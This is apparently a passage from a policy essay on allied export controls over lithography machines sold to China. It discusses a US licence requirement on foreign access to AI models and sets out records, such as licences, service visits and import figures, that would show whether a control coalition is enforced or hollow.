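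The US government gave the allies another reason to want alternatives in 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. In American export law, the term "foreign person" normally covers a hospital in Utrecht, a bank in Osaka or a Korean engineer on a temporary visa in California. Although the chip rules had put the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the most trusted group of countries, the letter's requirement applied to their citizens as it did to other foreigners.

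That licence requirement came closer to a pure safety measure than almost any chip control, because the government feared misuse. It treated all foreign countries alike but did not apply to Americans, who are capable of the same misuse. An ally that accepted catastrophic risk as a reason to deny China immersion lithography machines would therefore have reason to ask whether Washington might use the same argument to deny the ally AI models.

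The United States could respond by promising its allies access to American models. A coalition agreement might guarantee companies in member states the same terms as American companies, provided they met the same security standards. This would give the allies something they value in return for lost sales. It would also give them a reason to enforce the rules, because a government that allowed prohibited machine exports could lose the guarantee. But the United States might refuse, because the agreement would limit what an American president could do in an emergency.

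Finally, the list could become too easy to comply with. If the allies dropped the inspections but still refused to export EUV machines to China, they would comply almost perfectly but change very little, because China already has plenty of immersion machines. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) describes the bill's ban on all exports of immersion machines as the main way it extends the current rules. Safety requires some control over what immersion machines print, but it does not require that ban.

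Under a narrower list, the Netherlands and Japan would probably keep the EUV ban and their limits on advanced factories, because they already administer both under their own laws. They are much less certain to end servicing at a factory that refused inspectors. Neither has done so under US pressure, and a written appeal to catastrophic risk is unlikely to persuade them when that pressure has not. Access to American models, or a visible AI disaster, might change their minds.

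### Signs of a hollow coalition

Members of a hollow coalition would keep the official control list but be lax about licensing, servicing and enforcement. Outsiders would have to look for evidence of this in records of what companies shipped and repaired.

| Record | If the coalition works | If it is hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for factories that refuse inspection | No approvals | Approvals one by one, often for "mature" production |
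| Service visits and replacement lasers | Stop soon after an owner refuses inspection | Continue, perhaps through local subcontractors |
| Sales that another member has refused | Members consult before approving them | A second supplier takes the order |
| Chinese import figures for lithography machines | Agree with the exporters' licence records | Exceed them, or jump before each deadline |
| Inspections | Regular visits that sometimes find violations | Few visits and no findings |

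The overall approval rate would be a poor guide. In a safety-limited regime, officials should approve most applications, because most chip factories do not make accelerators. A low rate could be a bad sign if it meant officials were refusing harmless sales to look strict. The approvals that matter are for factories that have refused inspection or already make advanced chips, of which there may be only a few dozen.

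Servicing records would be harder to explain away. If each lithography machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, a factory with 30 of them needs about 60 visits a year. If its owner turned inspectors away in January and ASML's engineers still made 55 visits by December, the Dutch government could not plausibly claim to be enforcing the inspection condition, whatever rules it had published. If the visits stopped but the factory kept up its output, inspectors would look for subcontractors and unauthorised parts.

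The public cannot currently see most of these records. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Dutch government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports. Governments have good reasons to protect commercial secrets, but coalition members could share the full records with one another and publish totals by type of machine and factory. Without this exchange, Japan could not tell whether the Netherlands was refusing the same customers, and each would still have reason to suspect that the other's companies were taking business from its own.
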